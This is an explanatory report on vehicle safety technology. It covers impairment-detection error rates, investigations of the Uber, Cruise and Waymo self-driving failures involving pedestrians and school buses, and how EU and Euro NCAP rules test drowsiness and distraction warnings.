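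In late 2025 NHTSA announced plans to research a telltale, or dashboard indicator, for drunk-driving prevention technology. A warning alone probably wouldn't satisfy Section 24220, which requires the system to "prevent or limit" driving. A speed cap might, although driving very slowly on a motorway is also dangerous.

The right response also depends on when the system detects impairment. NHTSA thinks preventing the car from moving is likely to work well if the system detects impairment before the trip starts. Once the car is moving, stopping it in its lane could cause a crash. A breath or touch sensor could in principle give a result before the car moves, but the experimental camera systems needed a minute or more of driving. Cameras are therefore better suited to warnings and gradual restrictions than to keeping a car parked.

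The next table shows how a second check or a higher threshold would change the number of interventions. Each row starts from the detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy. The first check is independent of the detector and is right 99 per cent of the time. Another, weaker check also confirms 99 per cent of impaired drivers but clears only half of the wrongly flagged drivers, because it tends to repeat the detector's errors. The last row assumes a higher alcohol threshold raises specificity to 99.99 per cent and lowers sensitivity to 80 per cent.

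| When the car intervenes | Sober trips stopped | Impaired trips stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After any flag | 227 million | 127 million | 36 per cent |
| After an independent second check | 2.3 million | 126 million | 98 per cent |
| After a check that repeats half the false alarms | 113 million | 126 million | 53 per cent |
| Only above a higher alcohol threshold | 23 million | 102 million | 82 per cent |

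An independent second check greatly reduces false alarms but misses about 1.3 million more impaired trips. A second check with the same camera is unlikely to be independent, because a driver's narrow eyes or night shift would affect both results. A breath sensor would be a better check on a camera if it could distinguish the driver's breath from a drunk passenger's.

Raising an alcohol sensor's threshold mainly protects drivers just under the limit from false alarms. Suppose the sensor's readings vary around the true level in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. A driver at 0.07 has a 16 per cent chance of a reading of 0.08 or more, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching 0.10. But if the car acts only at 0.10, its chance of stopping a driver at 0.09 falls from 84 to 16 per cent. It would still stop about 98 per cent of drivers at 0.12. The car could display a warning at 0.08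 and refuse to start at 0.10.

An ordinary breath test would be the most obvious second check, and it would let a sober driver end a lockout. With the 99.9 per cent detector, cars would prompt drivers for one on about 354 million trips a year, or one in 640. But blowing into a tube is a direct action by the driver, so NHTSA would have to decide whether a system still counts as passive if it prompts for a breath test only after the detector flags the driver.

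## Pedestrians, school buses and crash victims misread by self-driving cars

An automated driving system controls the car, so misjudging someone on the road can lead directly to a collision, whereas a person is usually still in control when a driver monitoring system makes a mistake. Investigators or the companies have described three cases in detail: an Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle, a Cruise car that dragged an injured pedestrian, and Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses.

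To drive safely past a person, the software has to detect that something is there, classify it, predict where it will go and choose an action. If a man is standing at the kerb, for instance, the sensors detect a solid object 40 metres ahead, the software labels it a pedestrian and predicts that he may step out, and the car slows down. Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so a mistake in one can cause mistakes in the next, but a later step can also compensate for it. For example, software that can't tell a wheelchair from a bicycle can still brake for either one.

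### A woman with a bicycle in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental automated driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

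Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. After that, most labels came from the lidar, a roof sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
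| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its wrong labels affected how it predicted her movement. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

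Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. If the woman was walking at 1.4 metres a second, she would move 0.7 metres in half a second. From her positions at the start and end of that half second, the software could calculate her speed and predict that she would be 2.8 metres further across the road two seconds later. But each new label left it with only one position, which isn't enough to calculate a speed. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across it.

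Even a correct pedestrian label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 116 metres away. The software could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

Uber must have known that people sometimes cross in the middle of a block. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and its training prepared operators for them. The NTSB found that the woman had crossed illegally and that methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement. That may explain why she walked in front of the car, but a self-driving car in a city has to handle people who cross unsafely.

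### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car did not alert her when the pause began.

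After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have made even immediate braking less effective. The car could decelerate at up to 7 metres per second squared, but that rate could rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds. The car had about 22 metres left when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the permitted build-up, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, at which a pedestrian is much more likely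 to survive.

The Volvo had its own automatic braking, but Uber's self-driving system switched it off whenever the Uber system was engaged, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged a similar encounter on a closed course, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

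### The operator's phone

The safety operator, Uber's main protection in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

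A camera inside the car recorded all of this. Uber could review the recordings afterwards but rarely did, and it had removed the second operator from each test car. On the previous lap, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road. A driver monitoring system that sounded an alarm after a few seconds might have ended that glance and discouraged later ones. After the crash, Uber added real-time monitoring and brought back the second operator.

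Uber also changed the driving software. The new version kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer paused before emergency braking. When Uber ran the crash data through it, the software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than four seconds left. This is weak evidence that the software had improved in general, because Uber tested it on the crash that had exposed the faults. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

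### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved forward with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of its robotaxi's collision with a pedestrian. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the software had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the collision. Exponent attributed the impact to the other driver, who had launched her into the robotaxi's path.

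The worst software error came afterwards, when the system classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The woman was under the car, and any movement could injure her further. Pulling over makes sense when another car has scraped a door, because stopping in a traffic lane can cause a second crash.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph. That took less than two seconds, so a remote employee would have had almost no chance to intervene. The car also had no need to pull over, because it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The software didn't register this because it had misjudged the car's position.

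The sensors were working, and a wide-angle camera on the car's left side captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify them or track her.

The software might have prevented the dragging by combining information from before and after the impact. It had tracked a pedestrian close to the car, registered a collision, and then lost track of the pedestrian. Someone who disappears from tracking at the moment of a collision may well be under the car. A rule to stay still after any collision until a person has checked would have prevented the dragging without requiring the software to recognise the pedestrian's legs. It would also leave some cars blocking traffic after minor scrapes.

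Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November. In a description of the defect quoted by NHTSA, the company said that the car could try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In a statement, Cruise acknowledged the department's complaint that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

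### Why Waymo cars drove past school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). Texas law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped, and the school district in Austin had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars by early December. In one of them, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

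The cars had usually detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it before the fault occurred. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The rule had caused no known problem around stopped school buses until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting Waymo was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

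This resembles distribution shift, except that the change was in the software while the buses and streets stayed the same. The old rule was receiving different predictions from a new method. Testing that method by itself might not have exposed the problem, because the dangerous behaviour appeared only when it was combined with the rule.

Waymo released the changed software on 20 August 2025, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. The first known incident was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that such incidents had become more frequent. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction that prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over not blocking other vehicles. It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. The filing lists 12 related traffic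 citations and no collisions.

### The violations after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that can't explain the later cases. By January the district had counted 23 violations, and its spokesman told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall.

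One later case had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo with no passengers approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction on the morning of 12 January 2026 and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the Waymo drove past the bus.

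Most people would want the software to stop the car and request help when uncertain, as it did here. The worker gave the wrong answer, but Waymo had also designed a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past the bus. Waymo could instead require a second worker to agree, or keep the car stopped while its cameras detect a stop arm. Either rule would cause longer delays when the software mistook something else for a stop arm.

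Five human drivers passed the same bus, including one who followed the Waymo. That gives some support to Waymo's argument that people are also bad at stopping for school buses. The passing traffic may also have made it harder for the remote worker to recognize that drivers had to stop for the bus. This is a guess, and NTSB has not determined the cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The agency had found that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

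In its filing, Waymo links 12 citations and one incident without a citation, all before 17 November, to the original fault. If NHTSA counted all 13, at least 14 others must have come later to make up a majority, so that total would be at least 27.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but incidents don't always lead to citations, as the one on 22 September shows. There were also far fewer school buses to pass while schools were closed for the summer.

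NTSB's separate investigation has been open since January 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. NTSB can only recommend changes, but NHTSA's query could lead to another recall. Both agencies are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

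### Blocking emergency workers

In July 2026 NHTSA demanded that driverless cars stop obstructing emergency workers. This problem is nearly the opposite of the one with school buses, because a car that stays still whenever it is uncertain is safer beside a school bus but may block a fire engine. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles was meant to prevent such obstruction, but it led cars to drive past children.

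To respond correctly to red flashing lights, a self-driving car's software has to identify what type of vehicle is showing them and whether that vehicle is trying to move. Other vehicles need to move aside for an ambulance coming up from behind but stay where they are for a school bus picking up children. At a fire or crash, the software may also have to work out that a firefighter's raised hand overrides a green traffic light. Even if the car detects and classifies everything correctly, it could still choose to wait in the one gap that an ambulance needs.

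### Unfamiliar sights and bad rules

The table separates the steps at which each system failed. The Cruise and Waymo cases have two rows each because the software faced two different problems in each case.

| Case | Detection | Classification | Prediction | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Worked | Never labelled the woman a pedestrian | Dropped her past positions and had no goal for crossing outside a crosswalk | Paused, then did not brake hard |
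| Cruise before the impact | Worked | Worked | Another driver's collision suddenly changed her path | Did not avoid her |
| Cruise after the impact | Detected her legs only briefly | Misjudged the collision and did not recognise her | Had no track of her to use | Pulled over instead of staying still |
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Worked | Apparently worked | Calculated that the car was in the way | Put moving on ahead of staying stopped |
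| Waymo, 12 January 2026 | Worked | Uncertain, then a remote worker answered wrongly | No known failure | Followed the worker's answer |

Unfamiliar scenes probably contributed to the classification errors by Uber's and Cruise's software. Someone walking beside a bicycle doesn't have the outline of an ordinary pedestrian or a cyclist, and legs sticking out from under a car are a much rarer sight. This is an inference from how unusual the scenes were, and confirming it would require knowing what examples the software was trained on.

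Most of the other failures came from rules that people had written. Uber's engineers programmed the software to discard past positions when an object's label changed, to leave out crossings away from a crosswalk, and to pause before braking. Cruise's engineers had the car pull over after certain collisions, and Waymo's decided how to weigh blocking a bus against passing it. More training data would not have corrected these rules. More drives around Tempe would have recorded more people crossing mid-block, but Uber's software would still have discarded their past positions whenever their labels changed.

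A bad rule can also make a classification error much more dangerous. If Uber's software had kept the woman's past positions, it might have predicted that an object was crossing the road, whether it classified it as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". The car would then have had several seconds to slow down.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's main reply to its critics is that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when the company announced the school bus recall, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. That is a rate about 92 per cent lower.

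To make such a comparison, researchers divide crashes by miles driven, for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo can count its own crashes and miles accurately, but the human rate is an estimate. People don't report every minor crash to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's cars work in cities, where there are more pedestrians, so comparing them with a national average that includes empty motorways would also be unfair to Waymo. On the other hand, a company that chooses where and in what weather its cars operate could avoid some of the conditions that human drivers face.

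The ratio is also less certain when it is based on few crashes. Suppose human drivers would have caused 48 pedestrian injuries over the same distance and Waymo caused four. The ratio is twelve, but the 95 per cent interval for the true ratio runs from about five to 44. With 480 and 40 injuries, it narrows to about nine to 17. Even a ratio of five would be a large advantage, so this uncertainty doesn't overturn Waymo's claim. A poorly chosen human benchmark could weaken the claim more, because driving more miles would not correct the error.

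Waymo also says its cars are better than people around school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated this claim when NTSB began its investigation and added that none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). A fair test would compare the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which Waymo cars and human drivers pass illegally, rather than violations per mile. Waymo's safety board reviewed the rate for human drivers, according to the company's recall filing, but the filing includes no figures.

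The absence of collisions in 27 illegal passes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if cars hit a child in one of every hundred illegal passes, which would be a terrible record, there would be a 76 per cent chance of no collisions in 27 passes (0.99²⁷).

### How a safe average can hide a repeated error

A robotaxi could injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous around school buses. The next table uses invented numbers for 100 million miles of driving. In this example, a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, human drivers illegally pass 1 per cent of these buses and robotaxis pass 5 per cent, and one illegal pass in a thousand injures a child.

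| In 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses met | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Illegal passes | 100 | 500 |
| Children injured in those passes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Other pedestrians injured | 60 | 5 |
| All pedestrians injured | 60.1 | 5.5 |

The robotaxis are about eleven times safer for pedestrians overall but five times more dangerous beside a school bus. The school bus error barely affects the average because cars seldom meet stopped school buses and most illegal passes injure no one.

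Uber's record before the Tempe crash also gave no sign that its software couldn't follow a person whose label kept changing. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. The Uber was the striking vehicle in only two, hitting a bent post in one and a parked car in the other.

Every Waymo with the same software can repeat the same mistake, in every city where it operates, until the company corrects it. A human driver who ignores school buses endangers children on only a few routes, and a fine may change that driver's behaviour. A good correction can reach the whole Waymo fleet in days, but the incidents after November 2025 show that it is risky to assume a correction has worked just because every car has received it.

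School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. If Waymo's overall safety claim is right, stopping all its cars could lead to more injuries, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. But a pause limited to streets where school buses are stopping would affect few trips and keep the cars out of the situation they have handled worst, so the average crash rate is a poor reason to refuse it.

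### Comparing pedestrians with drivers

Self-driving software, like a driver monitoring system, has to infer a state or an intention from appearance. A pedestrian who steps towards the kerb may be about to cross, or may only want a better view of the traffic.

The road-facing software usually gets more data than a single infrared camera can provide. Uber's test car had lidar, radar and cameras covering every direction, and they detected the woman in time. But the car had to act within seconds, whereas a drowsiness detector can collect evidence for a minute or more.

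Waiting to react is therefore more dangerous for a self-driving car than for a driver monitor. The yawn detector that held back its alerts for about a second gave far fewer false ones, and the delay put nobody in much danger. Uber's one-second pause was also meant to reduce false alarms, but the car travelled about 19 metres during it. False alarms are also more serious in self-driving, where they may cause hard braking in front of another car rather than an unwanted chime. A missed detection may hurt a pedestrian who never chose to rely on the system.

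Developers can check predictions about pedestrians more easily than estimates of drowsiness, because a car's recordings show where a pedestrian went, but nobody can go back and measure how sleepy a driver was. A company can compare each prediction with the person's position two seconds later and look for situations in which the software is often wrong. Uber had recordings from its test drives in Tempe, and checking its predictions for people crossing mid-block this way could have exposed the fault before anyone was hurt.

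## How Europe tests drowsiness warnings

The United States has yet to propose a rule on impaired drivers, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) already requires drowsiness and distraction warnings in cars, vans, lorries and buses. The dates for the drowsiness warnings are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.4.2021* (2021), and those for the distraction warnings are in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023).

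| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Models approved for the first time | From 6 July 2022 | From 7 July 2024 |
| All new vehicles | From 7 July 2024 | From 7 July 2026 |
| What the car monitors | Steering, lane position or similar | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera facing the driver | Optional | Needed in practice |

The European Commission's detailed drowsiness rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), requires cars to monitor driving for signs of drowsiness and recommends using steering or lane position. Carmakers can add a camera, but they can comply without one.

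The system has to work day and night at speeds from 65 to 130 km/h, on roads with several lanes and visible markings. The rule doesn't require it to work in towns, where drivers steer and brake too irregularly for the software to detect drowsiness.

### Ten drivers and a nine-point scale

No machine can imitate a sleepy driver, so carmakers test their systems on people and give the results to the approval authority. Carmakers need at least ten participants who did not help develop the system. The test can take place in a simulator or on a road. On a road, someone must be ready to take over, such as a second driver with duplicate pedals.

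Participants rate their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) about every five minutes. The car may warn them at level 7 and must warn them at level 8, which means they are sleepy and making some effort to stay awake.

The testers then match the car's warnings with the ratings. A warning is correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. A detection counts as missed only if the rating rises to 8 or 9 without a warning and, if the drive continues, the next rating is also 8 or 9. The table shows how this works.

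| Successive ratings | Warning from the car | How the test counts it |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7 | Between the two ratings | Correct detection |
| 7, 8, 8 | None | Missed detection |
| 7, 8, 7 | None | Correctly silent, but recorded as an outlier |
| 7, 8, 6 | None | Excluded as unreliable |
| 4, 4 | Between the two ratings | False alarm, with no effect on the result |

These rules favour the carmaker. A system gets credit for warning at level 7 but is not penalised if it doesn't warn. The excluded sequence, 7, 8, 6, might come from a careless participant, but it might also come from someone who nearly dozed off and then recovered, as drowsy people often do.

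The test also excludes the system's learning phase, for up to 30 minutes. A car could therefore pass without having to detect a night-shift worker who falls asleep 20 minutes into the drive home.

### How a system can pass while missing most drowsy periods

The pass mark is based on sensitivity, the share of drowsy periods in which the car gives a warning. Testers calculate each participant's sensitivity and average the results. The system passes if the average is above 40 per cent in a simulator or above 35 per cent on an open road.

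Suppose a carmaker tests ten people on the road. Four of them have one drowsy period each, and the car warns all four. The other six repeat the drive and have three drowsy periods each, but the car never warns them.

| Participants | Drowsy periods each | Periods with a warning | Sensitivity of each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 per cent |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 per cent |

The average sensitivity is (4 × 100 + 6 × 0) ÷ 10, or 40 per cent, so the system passes. It detected only 4 of the 22 drowsy periods (18 per cent) and never warned six of the ten people.

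Carmakers can choose a second way to pass, which the Commission prefers because it is meant to ensure the system works for nearly everyone. The lower bound of a 90 per cent confidence interval must be above 20 per cent in a simulator, or 17.5 per cent on the road. The Commission explains that the 20 per cent threshold means 95 per cent of participants have a sensitivity above 20 per cent. If sensitivities follow a bell curve with an average of 38 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, 95 per cent of people are above 38 − 1.645 × 10, or about 21.6 per cent. That system would pass in a simulator, although its average is below 40 per cent. The system in the table would fail this second test because its results vary so much between people.

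Ten people are also too few to measure sensitivity well. If each of ten drivers has one drowsy period, a system that detects 30 per cent of drowsy periods in the long run has a 35 per cent chance of warning at least four drivers and passing the road test. A system that detects half of drowsy periods has a 17 per cent chance of failing.

The Commission deliberately set a low standard so that it would be "realistic and attainable" with technology it considered relatively immature. That is reasonable for a first rule, but approval doesn't guarantee that a system will usually warn drivers when they are sleepy.

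### No limit on false alarms

The rule requires carmakers to "avoid or minimise" errors in real driving. It defines false positives, but it sets no limit on them and leaves them out of the pass mark. A device that chimed every five minutes, whatever the driver was doing, would score 100 per cent for sensitivity, because every drowsy period would contain a chime. Other parts of the rule would bar that device because it doesn't analyse the person's driving, but a real system that warned alert drivers several times an hour could pass.

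The approval authority's technical experts review the carmaker's data and run at least one test, proposed by the carmaker, in which the system should warn the driver. They can repeat a failed run twice. This process confirms that the warning works but doesn't measure how often it sounds for no reason.

The same approach is spreading beyond the EU. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum voted 35 to 0 to adopt a drowsiness regulation based on the EU's. The forum adopted a distraction regulation by the same vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). Both were due to take effect on 20 October 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026), which approved the EU's votes in favour, notes that the new regulations will bind the EU.

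### Testing distraction on command

Distraction is easier to test than drowsiness because a person can look at their knee when asked but can't become sleepy on request. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) require a warning when the driver looks down, roughly 30 degrees or more below eye level, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or faster. From 20 km/h to just under 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. A driver can therefore travel further without looking up before the warning is required at 49 km/h (82 metres) than at 50 km/h (49 metres).

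A test driver looks at up to 14 places, including each knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen, once at low speed and once at higher speed. If the car misses a glance, the testers repeat it. The whole system fails if it misses a glance at the same place two more times. This test is much stricter than the drowsiness test, which a system can pass even if it misses most drowsy periods.

By default, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard, so the authority's own test leaves out some of the features that confuse cameras most. The carmaker must separately provide evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, within limits the carmaker describes. As with drowsiness warnings, a false alarm doesn't count against the system.

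The Commission also bars the distraction system from identifying the driver by face, although the system can use a camera. The drowsiness rule has a similar ban on facial recognition. These bans protect privacy but limit one way to avoid misreading narrow eyes. A car can measure the driver's normal eye opening during a trip, but it can't use facial recognition to retrieve a measurement from an earlier trip.

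The Commission plans further distraction requirements by July 2027. They may cover repeated short glances and drivers whose minds have wandered while their eyes are on the road.

### What Euro NCAP adds

Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars. It can't stop a carmaker from selling a car, but a poor rating can put buyers off. In its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), driver monitoring is worth 25 points, with 15 for detecting distraction and phone use and 10 for the states below.

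| State | What the system has to detect | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | KSS above 7, or an equivalent measure | 2 |
| Other impairment | Effects of alcohol or drugs, for example | 2 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | 2 |

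A drowsiness warning alone earns half a point. The other one and a half points require the car to make its safety systems more sensitive, for example by giving collision warnings or braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier. At 100 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in that time, which could matter to someone with slow reactions. Making the systems more sensitive is also sensible when the car is unsure whether the driver is drowsy, because an alert driver may never notice the change.

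Carmakers must show that the system works for men and women aged about 16 to 80, for small and large people, and for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. It must also cover eye openings of 6 to 12 mm. Driver B in the earlier example, whose lids were 6 mm apart, is at the lower limit of that range, and a driver whose eyes open only 5.5 mm is outside it.

The system must also work when the driver has a beard or wears a face mask or ordinary glasses. If dark sunglasses, a hat, long hair or heavy eye make-up stops it working, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds. Mazda's description of its camera did not mention such a warning.

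The system must keep working while the driver talks. For singing, laughing, eating and sneezing, the carmaker only has to describe whether and how they affect the system. A car could therefore earn full points even if it mistakes singing for yawning.

### Recommended error rates

Unlike the EU rule, Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) gives a figure for false alarms. The guidance's values are recommendations for the evidence carmakers submit, not pass marks.

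| State | Recommended detection rate | Recommended false alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 40 per cent | 0.5, shared with other impairment |
| Other impairment | Not defined | 0.5, shared with drowsiness |
| Microsleep | 40 per cent | 0.01 |
| Sleep | 40 per cent | 0.005 |
| Unresponsive driver | 60 per cent | 0.001 |

At half a false alert an hour, someone who drives an hour a day would get one every other day. If drivers have one drowsy period in every 100 hours of driving, then in 1,000 hours a system that only just met the drowsiness recommendations would detect four of the ten drowsy periods and give 500 false alerts. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

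Drowsiness and other impairment share a figure because the car responds to both in the same way, so it doesn't have to tell a drunk driver from a tired one. But there is no recommended detection rate for alcohol or drugs, so a buyer can't tell from the points for "other impairment" how many drunk drivers the car would detect.

The suggested amount of test driving is too small to check the lowest false alert rates. Carmakers would record 30 to 100 hours by day and the same by night. The recommended rate for false sleep alerts is 0.005 an hour, or one in 200 hours. A system with four times that rate would have a 30 per cent chance of giving no false sleep alerts in the minimum 60 hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the recommended rate would take about 600 hours of driving without a false sleep alert.

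The guidance also suggests including only one person whose eyes open 6 to 8 mm in the false-alert recordings. If the system gives that person no false alerts, that would be weak evidence that it will give none to others with similar eyes.

Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), laboratories judge drowsiness detection mainly from the carmaker's evidence, though they can investigate it themselves. They test microsleep and sleep detection directly. A test driver wearing a randomly chosen accessory, such as sunglasses or a cap, closes their eyes, and the laboratory times the warning. This test doesn't show whether the system notices the slow drooping of the eyelids that comes first.

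### Sleepiness ratings as ground truth

Both the EU and Euro NCAP define drowsiness using the Karolinska scale, so their tests depend on people judging their own sleepiness correctly. Åkerstedt's road tests support the scale, but the rested drivers in the American road study tended to rate themselves as sleepier than observers rated them.

Errors in drivers' ratings can make a car look better or worse in the EU test than it is. If a driver who is really at 8 gives a rating of 7, the car looks better because it gets credit for a warning but no penalty for failing to warn. If an alert driver gives a rating of 8, the car may look worse because the lack of a warning counts as a miss. If the car does warn that driver, the false alarm counts as a success.

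Asking for a rating every five minutes can also rouse the driver by breaking the monotony. The Commission recommends muting the car's warnings during the test so that they don't change the participant's state before the next rating, but the questions could change it too. If a question makes the driver steer more steadily for a minute or two, the signs of drowsiness that the car measures will fade just as the driver reports being sleepy.

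Carmakers can use other measures if they show that these are valid. The rule names brain recordings and PERCLOS, and also allows ratings of driver video by at least three sleep experts working independently. It doesn't name reaction tests, which are common in sleep research.

| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Cheap, and linked to lane departures | Depends on honest and accurate judgement, and may rouse the driver |
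| Brain recording | Continuous, with no questions | Needs electrodes, and movement can disturb the signal |
| Reaction test | Measures lapses of attention directly | Gives the driver a second task or interrupts the drive |
| Eyelid measures | Continuous, with nothing to wear if a camera is used | Can mistake squinting or narrow eyes for drowsiness |
| Experts rating video | Doesn't disturb the driver | Depends on visible signs and on the experts agreeing |

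If a car uses PERCLOS, an eyelid measure, to detect drowsiness and the carmaker also uses it to decide which participants were drowsy, the test can count false alarms as correct detections. For example, a man squinting into the sun would be classed as drowsy both times. Brain recordings or reaction tests would be a better check on such a car.

A carmaker that uses a measure other than the Karolinska scale still has to show which value corresponds to level 8 on that scale. Using another measure can also make the timing more lenient. If it gives results more often than every five minutes, a missed detection counts only when the car has given no warning for ten minutes after the last result below the threshold. At 100 km/h, the driver would travel almost 17 kilometres in that time.

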